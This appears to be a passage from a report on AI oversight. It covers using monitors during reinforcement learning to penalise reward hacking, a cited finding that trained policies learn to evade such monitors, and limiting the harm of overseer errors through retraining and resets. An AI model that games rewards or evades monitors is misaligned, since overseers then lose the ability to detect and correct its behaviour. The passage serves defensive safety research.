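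Developers can instead use a monitor during training to penalize or discard suspicious outputs, but this makes the monitor part of the overseer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that policies can learn to evade such monitors, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work. They also found that judges kept out of training can become less accurate too.

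### Limiting the harm from remaining errors

Some wrong verdicts will probably remain after all these measures, so developers may also have to limit the harm each can do. In the safety case of Buhl and colleagues, developers regularly reset the research agent's datacentre and continue to train the agent during use. If a single decision can cause a loss of at most L and developers retrain after every k decisions, the total loss over T decisions grows in proportion to L·k·√T. The average loss per decision is about L·k/√T, ignoring constant factors. With k = 10, it falls from 0.1L after 10,000 decisions to 0.01L after a million.

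That calculation assumes a perfect training objective. If the overseer consistently approves a harmful decision in 1 per cent of cases, those errors can raise the average loss by as much as 0.01L, and further training with the same overseer will not remove this extra loss. It may be acceptable for an agent whose worst mistake wastes a day of computing, but not for one whose worst mistake is irreversible.
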